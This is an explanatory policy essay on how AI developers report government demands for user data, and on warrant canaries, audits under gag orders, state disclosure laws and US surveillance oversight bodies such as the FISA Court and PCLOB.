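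Transparency reports count legal demands, so they leave out data that agencies buy. If an agency bought chat records from an app company or a data broker, the lab whose model generated the answers would have no demand to report and might not know about the sale.

Labs also send information about users to outside bodies without waiting for a government request. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for suspected child abuse material, and Anthropic made 15,079. OpenAI's total is about 160 times the number of government requests it received. US law requires providers to report such material when they find it, and both labs publish these totals separately from government requests. Their tables include no count of other warnings to police, such as reports of users who seem to be planning an attack.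 OpenAI's emergency figure covers only formal requests from law enforcement.

These counts also exclude orders from private lawsuits. OpenAI (2026) handles civil demands separately, and its government reports would not include the 2025 court order in The New York Times's lawsuit. That order required OpenAI to keep conversations from far more people than there are accounts in all its reports combined.

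### Lines an AI developer could add

A more useful report would cover changes to products and government use as well as user data. The right-hand column gives the likely legal position in the United States. Courts have not considered most of these lines.

| Extra line | What it would reveal | Could a lab lawfully publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of criminal demands with a gag order | How often the lab could not notify a user | Yes, as Meta does |
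| Rejected requests, separate from those with no matching data | Whether the lab objects to bad demands | Yes, as AT&T does for criminal and civil demands |
| Accounts searched to answer reverse warrants | How many uninvolved users a search reached | Probably, as a total that doesn't identify a gagged case |
| Demands about business customers | How often agencies seek a company's data from its supplier | Yes for criminal demands, as Microsoft does |
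| Warnings to police on the lab's own initiative | How often the lab discloses data without a request | Yes, as a total |
| Government contracts with exceptions to the use restrictions | Where the public policy doesn't apply | Yes for unclassified contracts, if their terms allow it |
| Requests to change, delay or withdraw a model | Whether a government has influenced the safety stack | Yes if no gag or classification applies |
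| National security demands for the chatbot alone | Whether agencies use a large company's AI product as a source | Only with the government's agreement |
| Users whose chats the lab scanned under a FISA order | The reach of a search with few targets | Only with the government's agreement |

Microsoft reports that it received 190 criminal demands about enterprise customers in the second half of 2025, and that it disclosed content from three foreign enterprise customers whose data it stored outside the United States. An AI lab that sells mainly to other companies could publish the same kinds of figures.

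The line on changes to models would be the most relevant to a lab's public commitments, but it could mislead. If a lab reported one public request and had to omit a secret one, readers might think the number was complete. The lab would have to label the line as covering only requests it could disclose. A lab that reported zero would also have to decide what to do when that stopped being true, a problem that warrant canaries also raise.

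The 2015 law allows the government and a company to agree on a different time, form or manner of publication, which a lab could use for the lines that need the government's agreement. Facebook reached a similar agreement before the law existed. The government would probably refuse to let one lab publish more detail, since it argued in the Twitter case that such figures help adversaries choose a platform.

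That objection would be weaker against publishing a total for the whole industry. ODNI could publish the number of Section 702 targets whose chatbot accounts the agencies collected from, without naming any lab. A foreign official could not use that number to pick a chatbot that is monitored less, but users and lawmakers would learn whether AI conversations had become a major source of intelligence.

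## Warrant canaries and whether an AI developer could use one

A warrant canary is a regularly repeated statement that a company has received no secret order of a given kind. The company stops making the statement once it is no longer true. This is meant to reveal that the company has received its first such order, which a reporting band would hide. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because carbon monoxide made the birds ill before it harmed the miners.

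### How a canary works

The earliest warrant canaries were signs that librarians posted to announce that the FBI had not come and to ask readers to watch for the sign's removal. Online versions are published on a schedule and usually include a digital signature.

Suppose a small lab announces on 1 January that it has never received a national security letter, and promises to repeat the statement every three months. One of its officers signs the statement with a private cryptographic key. Readers can check the signature with the matching public key, so a hacker who took over the website could not forge an update. The officer also includes a recent headline to show that the statement was not signed months in advance. The *Canary Statement* from Riseup, an email provider for activists, links to a news article from November 2026 for this purpose. In February the lab receives a letter with a gag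 order. It publishes no update on 1 April, and anyone who checks may infer that it has received a letter.

The signature shows who approved the statement, but not whether it is true, because an officer could sign a false one dishonestly or under compulsion.

A company can end a canary by deleting a line or by letting the whole statement expire. First Look Media planned to let its canary expire, according to The Intercept's *First Look Media Publishes Warrant Canary, Releases AutoCanary* (2015). Expiry probably puts the company in a better legal position, because the government would have to make someone sign a new false statement to keep the canary going. If the canary were a permanent web page, the government could order the company to leave it unchanged.

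A carefully run canary is also slow to alert readers. EFF's *What is a warrant canary?* recommends waiting at least a few months after the period a statement covers before publishing it, so that the company has time to ask a court what to do. On that schedule, the lab's readers might not learn about the February letter until summer.

### Forced silence and forced lies

According to EFF, no US law stops a company from listing the kinds of orders it has not received, because a gag binds a company only once the company has been served. It is harder to say what the company may do after an order arrives.

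The case for canaries is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to force speech more strictly than its power to force silence. A court held that New Hampshire could not make its citizens display "Live Free or Die" on their license plates. Courts have upheld some compelled statements, such as cigarette warnings, but they generally require those statements to be true. EFF knew of no case in which a court had upheld a compelled falsehood. Just Security's *Twitter's First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question* quotes a 2011 opinion in which Judge Robert Sack also distinguished forced speech from forced silence. Sack doubted that Galileo's case would be so infamous if the Church had only forbidden him to say that the earth moves, instead of making him deny it.

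Wexler (2014), in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, adds that the government would struggle to show that it needed the company to lie. It already lets companies report the number of secret demands they receive in bands, so it could let a company replace its canary with a band. The government might reply that switching to a band would reveal the first order. Wexler also thinks canaries weaken the government's argument that a gag covers only information the company got from the government, since a company with a canary was already speaking about the subject before any order.

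The opposing argument is that removing a canary is itself a disclosure. If a company tells readers what its silence will mean and then falls silent, it has arguably revealed what the gag forbids it to reveal. The company also created the dilemma by promising to repeat a statement that an order could make false. In *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, Schneier (2016) predicted that "this sort of high-school trick won't fool judges for a minute", though he conceded that canaries seemed to be working so far.

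No published US ruling settles whether warrant canaries are legal. Twitter's lawsuit over its transparency report came closest. According to Just Security, the government had told Twitter that it could not report zero national security demands even if it had received none. The Ninth Circuit ruled against Twitter in 2023 because of what adversaries could learn from such figures, and they could learn the same kind of information from an intact canary. But Twitter had asked for permission before publishing, so the court did not have to decide whether the government could force Twitter to keep publishing something false.

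The court explained in its ruling that a company with one FISA order and no national security letters may not report that it has received no letters. If the small lab received a FISA order, it would probably have to withdraw its statement about letters even though the statement was still true, and readers would wrongly infer that it had received a national security letter.

EFF advises a company in this position to hire a lawyer and ask a court to rule that it does not have to publish a false statement. If the order came under FISA, the hearing would probably be secret. If the company lost, its canary would stay up, and readers of other companies' canaries would have no way to know that a court had allowed the government to compel a false one.

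### What happened to real canaries

Apple's 2013 transparency report included the sentence "Apple has never received an order under Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act", the law behind the bulk telephone-records orders. In September 2014, observers noticed the sentence had disappeared and speculated that Apple had received such an order. Wexler thinks it was probably a false alarm caused by a change in the report's format.

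The transparency report Reddit published in 2016 omitted its canary. Schneier concluded that Reddit had received a national security letter, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the letter concerned one user or millions, or whether Reddit was fighting it. He couldn't think of anything useful for readers to do.

By then a group of organizations including EFF was running Canary Watch, which listed canaries and monitored them for changes. The list grew from 11 canaries to almost 70 in about a year. One of the clearer signals came from Pinterest, which had reported "National security: 0" every quarter since 2013 and switched to a half-yearly band of 0–249 in 2015. Many other changes were hard to interpret. Companies updated their canaries days or weeks late, moved them to new addresses or changed the grammar. Some canaries vanished along with the whole website, and some came back later unchanged.

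The coalition closed Canary Watch in 2016. It said that the project had achieved its goals and that no court order or government request had prompted the decision, but acknowledged that "numerous false alarms" had made monitoring difficult. Companies published canaries as plain text, images and website banners, so a common format might have helped. NLnet's *Canarytail*, a later effort to standardize them, received a grant in 2021, but the planned work did not take place.

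Riseup's canary lapsed because of real orders. The group last updated it on 16 August 2016, and by November its users were worried. The Intercept's *Something Happened to Activist Email Provider Riseup, but It Hasn't Been Compromised* (2016) pointed out that the ten earlier updates had come two to more than four months apart, so the next one was not clearly late. A member of the group told the reporter that Riseup had received no national security order of any kind. In February 2017, Riseup revealed that it had received two sealed FBI warrants with a gag order. According to Riseup (2017), one concerned an extortion ring's contact address and the other an account used for ransomware.

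Readers who inferred a secret order were therefore right, but those who feared mass surveillance of activists were wrong. Riseup later narrowed its canary to events that could compromise users' security, because minor events had frightened users unnecessarily. The change should cause fewer false alarms, but the canary no longer covers gag orders, FISA orders or national security letters, the kinds of orders canaries were invented to expose.

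The warrant canary of SpiderOak, an online storage company, disappeared in August 2018. SpiderOak said it had only changed the canary. Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, thought that the company had either received an order or misunderstood how canaries work, and that "no one knows" which. Readers could not rely on SpiderOak's explanation, because a company under a gag order might have given the same one.

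Cloudflare's statements are more useful for an AI developer because they concern what the company has done, not which orders it has received. Cloudflare (2026) says that, as of 11 June, it had never handed over encryption keys, installed law enforcement equipment on its network or given law enforcement a feed of customers' content. It says it had also never altered content, redirected internet addresses or weakened its encryption at the request of law enforcement or anyone else. Cloudflare can receive an ordinary demand for one customer's records without changing any of these statements. It wrote in 2019 that it published the list partly because companies face daily pressure to do "seemingly small things easily and quietly".

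The list used to have a seventh statement, that Cloudflare had never dropped a customer because of political pressure. Cloudflare removed it in December 2019, after cutting off the forum 8chan, where people had posted material connected with mass shootings. Cloudflare's *First Half 2019 Transparency Report and an Update on a Warrant Canary* (2019) explained that the company could have argued about what "political pressure" meant but did not want to quibble over the wording of its promises. No secret order was involved, and because Cloudflare explained the change, readers had little reason to suspect one.

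### Payments as a signal

A large customer might bargain for a private signal instead. In October 2025, The Guardian and two partner publications reported on leaked Israeli documents about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon won in 2021. Android Authority's *Google calls allegations of 'secret code' in international cloud services deal 'absurd'* (2025) summarizes the alleged scheme. If a foreign authority obtained Israeli data under a gag order, the company would pay Israel a sum based on the telephone code of the authority's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 4,500 for Denmark (+45). If the company could not even hint at the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels. Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* reports that this payment would be due within 24 hours.

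Google called the accusations false and said that a request for proposals does not reflect the final contract. It called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong". Amazon's cloud division said it had no processes for circumventing its confidentiality obligations. Israel's finance ministry said the claim that its suppliers were breaking the law was baseless, but would not discuss the contract's terms. Without the signed contract, outsiders can't tell whether the companies agreed to the scheme, and there is no public evidence that such a payment was made.

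The scheme would be harder to defend in a US court than a canary. A company with a canary can argue that the government wants it to lie, but a company that owes a coded payment could obey the gag without lying, simply by not paying. The payment would be a new message, sent because of the order to the customer who is not supposed to know about it.

### What a missing canary is worth

How much a reader should infer from a canary's removal depends on how often canaries disappear for other reasons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab has a 2% chance of receiving a secret order in a given year. If it receives one, it has a 70% chance of removing its canary. If it doesn't, there is still a 5% chance that the canary disappears, perhaps because an employee forgot to update it or a lawyer rewrote the page.

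Among 1,000 such labs, 20 would receive an order and 14 of those would remove their canaries. Of the 980 labs without an order, 49 would remove theirs anyway. That makes 63 removals, of which 14, or about 22%, would follow an order. The other 937 canaries would remain, and six of them, or about 0.6%, would belong to labs that had received an order.

The removal therefore raises the probability of an order elevenfold, but an order is still the less likely explanation. Only the false-alarm rate changes in the next table.

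| Chance of removal without an order | Probability of an order after removal | Probability of an order if the canary is intact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.5% | 0.61% |
| 1% | 58.8% | 0.61% |
| 5% | 22.2% | 0.64% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 0.68% |
| 20% | 6.7% | 0.76% |

Reducing false alarms would help much more than making companies more reliable about removing canaries after an order. If every company that received an order removed its canary, but the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, a removal would mean only a 29% chance of an order. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise that chance to 59%, even if companies were no more reliable.

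A lab can reduce false alarms by publishing its canary on a fixed schedule and promising in advance to explain every harmless change, as Cloudflare did in 2019. An unexplained removal would then be stronger evidence of a secret order. This works only if the government cannot force the lab to give a false explanation.

The law also affects how often companies remove their canaries after an order. If courts forced most companies to keep them, so that only 5% removed them after an order, readers would learn nothing from a canary, because the probability of an order would be 2% whether it was there or not.

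An intact canary is also less reassuring at a company that is likely to receive orders. If a large lab had a 50% chance of receiving one, an intact canary would still leave a 24% chance that it had received one. Such a lab would do better to make statements about rare events, such as a demand for its model weights, than about national security demands in general.

### A canary for an AI developer

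OpenAI and Anthropic use reporting bands and do not appear to publish warrant canaries. EFF argued in 2014 that a company using a band must have received at least one demand, since otherwise it would have no duty to follow the government's format. That inference seems too strong for the labs, because a company might adopt a band before it receives any demands so that the first one causes no visible change. But if a lab has received even one such demand, the Ninth Circuit's reading of the law would probably stop it from reporting zero of any other kind.

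A lab could still follow Cloudflare's example and describe what it has done. A canary might contain these four lines, with a date and a signature:

| Subject | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| User data | We have never searched all our users' conversations for a government, or given a government a feed of all of them. |
| Classifiers | No classifier in our public products is weaker today because a government asked us to weaken it. |
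| Model weights | We have never given a copy of our model weights to a government or its contractors. |
| Use policy | Our public list includes every exception to our use restrictions that we have granted to a government. |

The line on user data would stay true if the lab received an ordinary warrant or a Section 702 directive for particular accounts. Apple's statement that it has received no orders for bulk data is a useful precedent, because Apple publishes it alongside bands that show hundreds of FISA demands. The government has apparently tolerated that statement, although it might object under the Twitter ruling that the company is reporting zero orders of one kind. The word "all" makes the line fairly precise, but a lab could search the conversations of every user in one country without making it false. If the lab had to remove the line, it could not truthfully restore it later, because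 the line begins "We have never".

The line on classifiers is more likely to be lawful, unless a FISA order required the change as part of surveillance. The bigger problem is that the line is imprecise, because engineers routinely adjust classifiers, often to stop them from blocking harmless requests, and an official's complaint might be one of several reasons for a change. The classifier that Anthropic added before restoring Fable 5 would not make this line false, because it made the safeguards stricter.

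Because the line covers only "today", the lab can put it back once it has restored the classifier. A statement that the lab had weakened nothing *this quarter* would be misleading, because it would become true again three months after a secret change even if the classifier were still weak.

Model weights are a better subject for a canary. Whether a copy has left the lab's control is a clear factual question, so there should be few false alarms. The lab would have to remove the statement permanently after one transfer, which is appropriate because it could never be sure that it had recovered every copy. But Anthropic might be unable to publish such a statement, since Claude already runs on systems that the Pentagon or its contractors control. It could then say only that it had never handed over weights *under compulsion*. The lab might also have agreed to a transfer in a classified contract,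 and a court might have less sympathy for a lab that chose to sign a secrecy clause than for one that received an unwanted order.

The line on use policy would last longest, because the lab could add exceptions to the list without changing the line. Only a secret exception would make it false. Its weakness is that it depends on what counts as an exception. If government lawyers decided that searching purchased data was not surveillance, the lab could accept their reading and add nothing to the list.

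If a warrant canary is divided into separate statements, a company can remove one and keep the others. Sayari, a corporate data supplier, uses this format in its *Warrant Canary* (2026), which has ten numbered statements and expires after 90 days. But Sayari warns that a change to any statement may mean that one or more of the ten no longer holds, which makes a single removal harder to interpret. More statements also create more chances for a false alarm. If each of four statements had an independent 5% chance of disappearing without an order, the chance of losing at least one would be about 19%.

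A change to a product can also signal a secret order, without any written statement. Wexler predicted in 2014 that companies would design systems so that people could interpret changes to them like a missing canary. Many observers interpreted Apple's withdrawal of its encrypted storage option in Britain in 2025 this way. A change to a lab's published retention period or encryption design could send a similar signal if outsiders could see it.

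### Publishing every exception

A lab could publish its list of exceptions even if it never published a canary. One reason to do so is that it could help the lab bargain with agencies. If a lab's policy allows secret exceptions, an agency that has obtained one can ask for another, and the few people who know about the request will find it hard to resist. But an agency seeking a secret exception from a lab that has promised its list is complete would be asking the lab to make a public statement false. The lab's negotiators could cite the promise when refusing, and employees and customers would know what the company had agreed to.

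An entry on the list could describe a type of use, such as foreign intelligence analysis, without naming an operation. That could ease an agency's concern about revealing classified work. The California court described Anthropic's separate terms for military work at about that level of detail in a public ruling. A stronger objection is that an agency could buy from a lab that keeps no list. The lab with a list would then lose the business, and the public might learn less than before. That risk would be smaller if several labs published lists.

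The promise would also have to cover exceptions that a government imposed. As drafted, the line refers only to exceptions the lab has *granted*, so a lab secretly ordered to allow a forbidden use could leave the line in place and remain technically truthful. If the line also covered imposed exceptions, the lab would have to remove it after such an order and might then have to defend the removal in a closed court.

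## What an outside auditor or official overseer could verify

A canary and a published list of exceptions both depend on the company's honesty, so readers might trust an outside auditor more. An auditor needs a precise claim to test, access to the evidence and the freedom to report the result. A gag order can stop the auditor from reporting, and classification can also block access to the evidence.

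### How secrecy interferes with an audit

If a lab hires an audit firm to check its claim that no customer has weaker safeguards than the public, the firm first has to settle whether "customer" includes government agencies and whether "safeguards" includes refusals that the lab trained into the model. It then asks for the filter settings on every account.

If a lab exempts an account because of a Section 702 directive, it can't show the directive to an outside auditor. A security clearance probably wouldn't help. The government refused to show its evidence to Twitter's own lawyer even after a background check, and it is unlikely to make an exception for an auditor checking a company's public claims.

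A national security letter may contain nothing classified, but its gag probably still stops the lab from disclosing the letter to an auditor who is testing a public claim. If the FBI permitted the disclosure, the auditor might learn that the claim was false but be unable to report it.

An auditor could also find the exemption without being told about it, as an entry in a settings file that nobody will explain. A gag does not obviously apply to an auditor who knows of no order, and that auditor could report the exemption as unexplained. The lab would probably ask the audit firm to leave it out of the report but could not say why.

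### Limiting the scope, qualifying the opinion or resigning

Accountants have long had rules for clients who withhold evidence. If the missing evidence is important but could affect only part of the result, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves everything "except for" the matter in question. If it could affect the whole result, the auditor gives no opinion or resigns. The auditor and the client can also agree at the start to leave a subject out of scope.

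Readers learn the least from a scope limit. An auditor can honestly exclude classified government work from a report, but the same exclusion could appear in a report on a lab that does no such work. A qualified opinion reveals more, possibly more than the law allows. If an auditor approved a lab's claims without reservation for three years and then added "except for certain legal demands", readers would infer that the lab had received a secret order, just as they would if a warrant canary disappeared. The government could object to both on the same grounds.

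An auditor's resignation attracts the most attention, but auditors also resign over fees and conflicts of interest. When a listed US company loses its financial auditor, it must tell investors within four business days and file a letter in which the auditor agrees or disagrees with the company's account. No equivalent rule covers firms that check AI safeguards, so one could resign without the public finding out.

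The best available compromise is for the firm to state in every client's report, starting before any order arrives, that its opinion does not cover demands the law forbids the client to reveal to it. The statement would not signal that an order exists, but it would keep readers from assuming that the firm had checked for one.

Auditors also ask executives to confirm in writing that they have handed over everything relevant. An executive who knows about a secret order but is barred from disclosing it can't honestly sign without noting an exception. An executive without a security clearance might not know about the order and could sign a false statement in good faith, so the confirmation is weak evidence unless the signer would have known about any such order.

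### Eight claims and the evidence for them

The table applies these limits to claims that AI developers make or could make. The last column gives the strongest conclusion an uncleared auditor could honestly write after finding no problems.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Could an uncleared auditor see it? | Strongest honest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab discloses user data only under valid process | Legal demands, matched with records of what left the lab | The lab's legal team | Most criminal demands without a gag. No classified ones | "Each disclosure we could see matched a valid demand" |
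| Users get notice unless the law forbids it | Notices, gag orders and their end dates | The lab and the courts | Partly, since courts seal many gag orders | "The lab sent notice in the ungagged cases we checked" |
| The lab erases deleted chats within 30 days | Storage systems, backups and preservation requests | The lab and its cloud host | Mostly | "The test chats we deleted were gone from the systems we examined" |
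| The deployed model is the evaluated one | Digital fingerprints of the weights, and deployment logs | The lab and its cloud host | Yes for the public service, no for classified systems | "The public service ran the evaluated model on the days we checked" |
| No customer has weaker safeguards | Filter settings and exemptions for every account | The lab, or the agency for a classified system | Commercial accounts, unless an order hides an exemption | "The commercial settings we received contain no unexplained exemption" |
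| The weights have not left the lab's control | Access logs, transfer records and contracts | The lab, cloud hosts and contractors | Partly | "The logs we examined show no unapproved transfer" |
| Government customers obey the use restrictions | Prompts, answers and the purpose of each task | The agency | No | "The unclassified contract contains these restrictions" |
| No classified exception exists | Every classified agreement, and the agency's legal advice | The agency and a few cleared staff | No | No opinion |

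An outside auditor can't verify the final two claims, for different reasons. Even with full access to the lab, an auditor couldn't check how an agency uses a model, because the lab often can't see this either. A classified exception might be kept in a safe at the lab's own office, but the auditor wouldn't be allowed to open it.

Claims that something never happens are also hard to test by sampling. If one account in a million has a secret exemption, an auditor who checks 10,000 accounts at random has a 1% chance of finding it. To find it reliably, the auditor would have to search all the settings at once, and would depend on the lab to supply a complete copy of them. Evidence from the hardware might reduce that dependence.

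A lab could make its claims easier to audit by rewording them. For example, it could replace "no customer has weaker safeguards" with "every exemption is in our register and was approved by two named officers". An auditor could then compare the register with customers' safeguard settings and question the officers about any difference. The new claim is weaker because it allows exemptions, but readers would have more reason to rely on it.

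### Private audits and graded assurance

Anthropic and OpenAI already pay accountants for SOC 2 reports, which assess a company's controls over security and sometimes confidentiality or privacy. In the more demanding version, the accountants test the controls over several months. The full reports usually go only to customers who agree to keep them confidential. An accountant might check that a lawyer reviews each government demand before staff release any data, but a SOC 2 report isn't designed to establish that a lab received no secret demand.

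In 2025 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR read passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, so outsiders had some check on whether the redactions hid a problem. This kind of review works for trade secrets, which a company can choose to share, but Anthropic could not have shared classified passages in the same way.

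Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Accountants make a simpler distinction between limited assurance, where they report that they noticed nothing wrong, and reasonable assurance, where they state that a claim is correct.

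Grades like these would keep a lab from presenting a two-week review as a full inspection. But they measure how hard the auditor looked and how much the company could have hidden, and a lab under a gag order isn't hiding evidence by choice. Even continuous verification couldn't cover a classified contract unless the government gave the auditor access. A grade should therefore come with a separate statement of what the law kept out of the audit.

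### What state laws let a developer redact

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon. It doesn't require an outside audit. An earlier version would have required yearly audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

Under SB 53, a developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law, which includes obeying a gag order. The developer must describe and justify the redaction, but only as far as the reason for it allows. A developer could therefore argue that a gag order prevented it from explaining a redaction or even disclosing that it had made one. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, which would help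 an investigator who later had the authority to read it.

The law could still produce an indirect sign of a secret order. A developer that materially changes its published framework has to post the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. If a secret order forced it to drop a safeguard described in the framework, it would have to publish a change it could not explain. The law also bars materially false or misleading statements about the developer's compliance with its framework, so leaving the old text up would be risky. But the law does not cover a developer's rule against tracking people unless that rule relates to catastrophic risk.

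New York lawmakers took a similar approach in the version of the RAISE Act passed in June 2025. That version let developers redact their public safety plans to protect information that state or federal law keeps confidential. State officials could ask for a fuller copy, but federal law could require redactions in that copy too. When federal law keeps the information secret, a state regulator is therefore in much the same position as a private auditor.

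### Officials with clearance

Officials with security clearances can get access to secret surveillance orders that a private auditor cannot see, but few of them are responsible for checking AI developers' public statements.

The FISA Court reviews the rules that agencies follow under Section 702 and the mistakes they report. It would examine a lab's directive mainly if the lab challenged the directive or the government asked the court to enforce it. The court can appoint outside advisers, known as amici curiae, to argue points that the government would not raise. Since 2024, it has normally had to appoint one for the yearly Section 702 review, but the adviser may address only the issues that the judges choose. Neither the court nor its advisers would ordinarily compare a directive with a lab's privacy policy.

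Inspectors general investigate the agencies they belong to. Unlike the lab or its auditor, an inspector general who suspected that analysts were using a model to profile Americans could demand the prompts. The inspector general reports to the agency's head and to Congress, and the details can stay classified. These offices have lost some independence since President Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. Newhouse (2026) noted in *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* that several of the oversight and personnel officials confirmed in August would lead agencies that the administration had downsized or otherwise weakened.

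Congressional committees have wider authority. Under the U.S. Code, the attorney general has 45 days to send them any FISA Court decision that contains a significant interpretation of the law. The committees could also summon a lab's executives to a closed hearing and ask about classified exceptions. But members can't freely tell the public what they learn. *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a speech in which Ron Wyden warned of a separate piece of "secret law" that affects Americans' privacy. He had asked several administrations to declassify it, and none had agreed.

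The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board comes closest to an independent auditor of surveillance. Its members can read classified files, and its earlier reports exposed misuse of Section 702. It should have five members from both parties, but it has had only one, the Republican Beth Williams, since early 2025. President Trump removed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, that January, and the Democratic chair was already due to leave. The board needs three members for a quorum. According to The Record, it can't open or close projects without a quorum, although its staff can continue work the full board had approved.

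LeBlanc and Felten sued, and a district judge ordered their reinstatement in May 2025. The D.C. Circuit suspended that order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). It then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a dispute over the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The case still seemed undecided on 13 November 2026, when James argued in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) that the court should side with the fired members.

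Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) on 2 April. They found that Section 702 provides valuable intelligence and that recent reforms had improved compliance. They also worried that FBI agents might now be searching for Americans' data too rarely and missing threats. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), these conclusions made "a strong case" for renewing the law.

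Critics questioned whether the board had really issued the report. In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it a "BethCLOB report". The Cato Institute (2026) likewise treated it as one member's publication. The board replied that its rules, which a full quorum adopted in October 2024, allow professional staff reports. That answers the procedural complaint, but the report still lacked the disagreement among members that might have tested the staff's conclusions.

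### The March 2026 opinion

The staff's finding about compliance soon looked doubtful. On 17 March, two weeks before the report came out, the FISA Court had issued a classified opinion about tools agencies use to search Section 702 data.

When Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, it required FBI agents to get approval and record a reason for each search for an American's messages. The Justice Department had to audit the searches. That August, the department's reviewers learned that an FBI filtering tool let agents run such searches without getting approval or recording a reason. The FBI didn't count these searches either. The department told the court that it had switched the tool off in early 2025.

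According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), which relies on reports in The New York Times and The Washington Post, the March 2026 opinion found that the FBI had been using a similar tool, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. The NSA and the CIA reportedly had such tools too. If so, all three agencies' search counts for 2025 are too low, and nobody audited the missing searches. The court still approved the surveillance for another year, so the judge evidently thought the agencies could fix the problem without stopping the collection.

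The early stages of official oversight went fairly well. Reviewers inside the government found the original tool, and a judge with access to classified evidence noticed when the problem returned. Congress received the opinion in April, but the public learned of it from the press and still has not seen the text.

Under the U.S. Code's *Declassification of significant decisions, orders, and opinions*, the Director of National Intelligence must review each significant FISA Court opinion for release and finish within 180 days of starting. The government met this deadline for the previous year's opinion. The court approved the certifications on 18 March 2025, and according to ODNI, the decision was public on 12 September, 178 days later.

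This time, senators tried to speed up the release. Wyden (2026) told colleagues on 13 April that the court had found "major compliance problems". The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA’s Biggest Backers* (2026) reported that Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the intelligence committee, warned Wyden of "consequences". Cotton also blocked an attempt to write the release into a 45-day extension of Section 702, according to The American Prospect (2026).

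Cotton and Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, instead wrote to the administration that they expected the opinion within 15 days. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, presented this as a promise of declassification, although the two senators had no power to release the text themselves. The administration missed the senators' date of 15 May. On 3 June, Wyden could offer colleagues only a classified letter describing the findings, and they and their cleared staff had to read it in a secure Senate office.

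The Senate has a procedure for publishing classified information against a president's wishes. The intelligence committee votes to release it, and if the president objects, the full Senate decides. There is no public sign that the committee tried this.

The legal deadline then passed too. Most accounts, including Baratta's *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (2026), put it on 13 September, 180 days after the ruling. The government's own public guidance also promises a review within 180 days of a ruling, according to VPNLab.io (2026), a technology site. Even if the statute counts from the start of the review, as the government could argue, the deadline was 27 October at the latest, because Cotton and Warner's letter described the review as already under way on 30 April.

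The Director of National Intelligence can waive publication to protect national security. The U.S. Code then calls for the attorney general to issue a public statement summarizing the court's interpretation of the law. The attorney general does not appear to have issued one. Senators Wyden and Adam Schiff asked the administration to explain the delay and name the officials responsible by 6 November. Laperruque (2026) argued in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration was breaking the law to hide misconduct.

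On 24 November the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act after its October request went unanswered. Similar lawsuits have been slow to produce results. The Cato Institute sued the FBI for records of its Section 702 violations, and a judge ordered their release in March 2026. The FBI finished reviewing the material within five days but held it for more than two weeks, and it withheld 14 pages in full.

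The government has published none of the opinion while Congress debates whether to restore the law. It may have good reasons to redact parts of it, since a description of the tools could reveal how analysts work, but those reasons don't explain why it hasn't released a redacted version, as it usually does.

This suggests that a cleared official could discover a classified exception to an AI developer's commitments and still be unable to tell users about it. The administration that negotiated the exception would usually also control its disclosure.

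### OpenAI's plan to support overseers

In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promised $5 million in training, technical support and product credits over the following year to bodies that oversee governments' use of AI for national security. OpenAI also plans to test tools that let authorized reviewers examine how a model contributed to a decision, including what officials typed, what the model answered and which other software it used. The company argues that reviewers with "paper-era methods" can't keep up with systems that work at machine speed.

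Reviewers couldn't audit the FBI's filtered searches because nobody had counted them, a weakness that better records would help fix. If a model automatically recorded each query, an inspector general could count the searches later, even if agents hadn't written down their reasons. OpenAI lists audit logs among the additional safeguards it may use in high-risk deployments. But the August plan doesn't commit OpenAI to keeping the logs on if an agency wants them off, and an agency could still run its searches with other software.

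The plan also leaves the overseers dependent on OpenAI. A body that uses its credits would rely on OpenAI's models to examine agencies that may use the same models, so one flaw could mislead both. OpenAI has tried to limit this by promising tools that work with other companies' models "where feasible" and by leaving the evidence and findings with the overseers. It hasn't named the recipients. If the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board were one of them, its staff could learn to use the tools, but without a quorum the board couldn't open a new investigation.

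Only authorized government officials will see the findings, because the material is secret. OpenAI has no right to publish an inspector general's conclusions. But OpenAI wants to judge the plan by whether the public has "stronger reasons to trust" government AI, and people can't base their trust on findings they never see.

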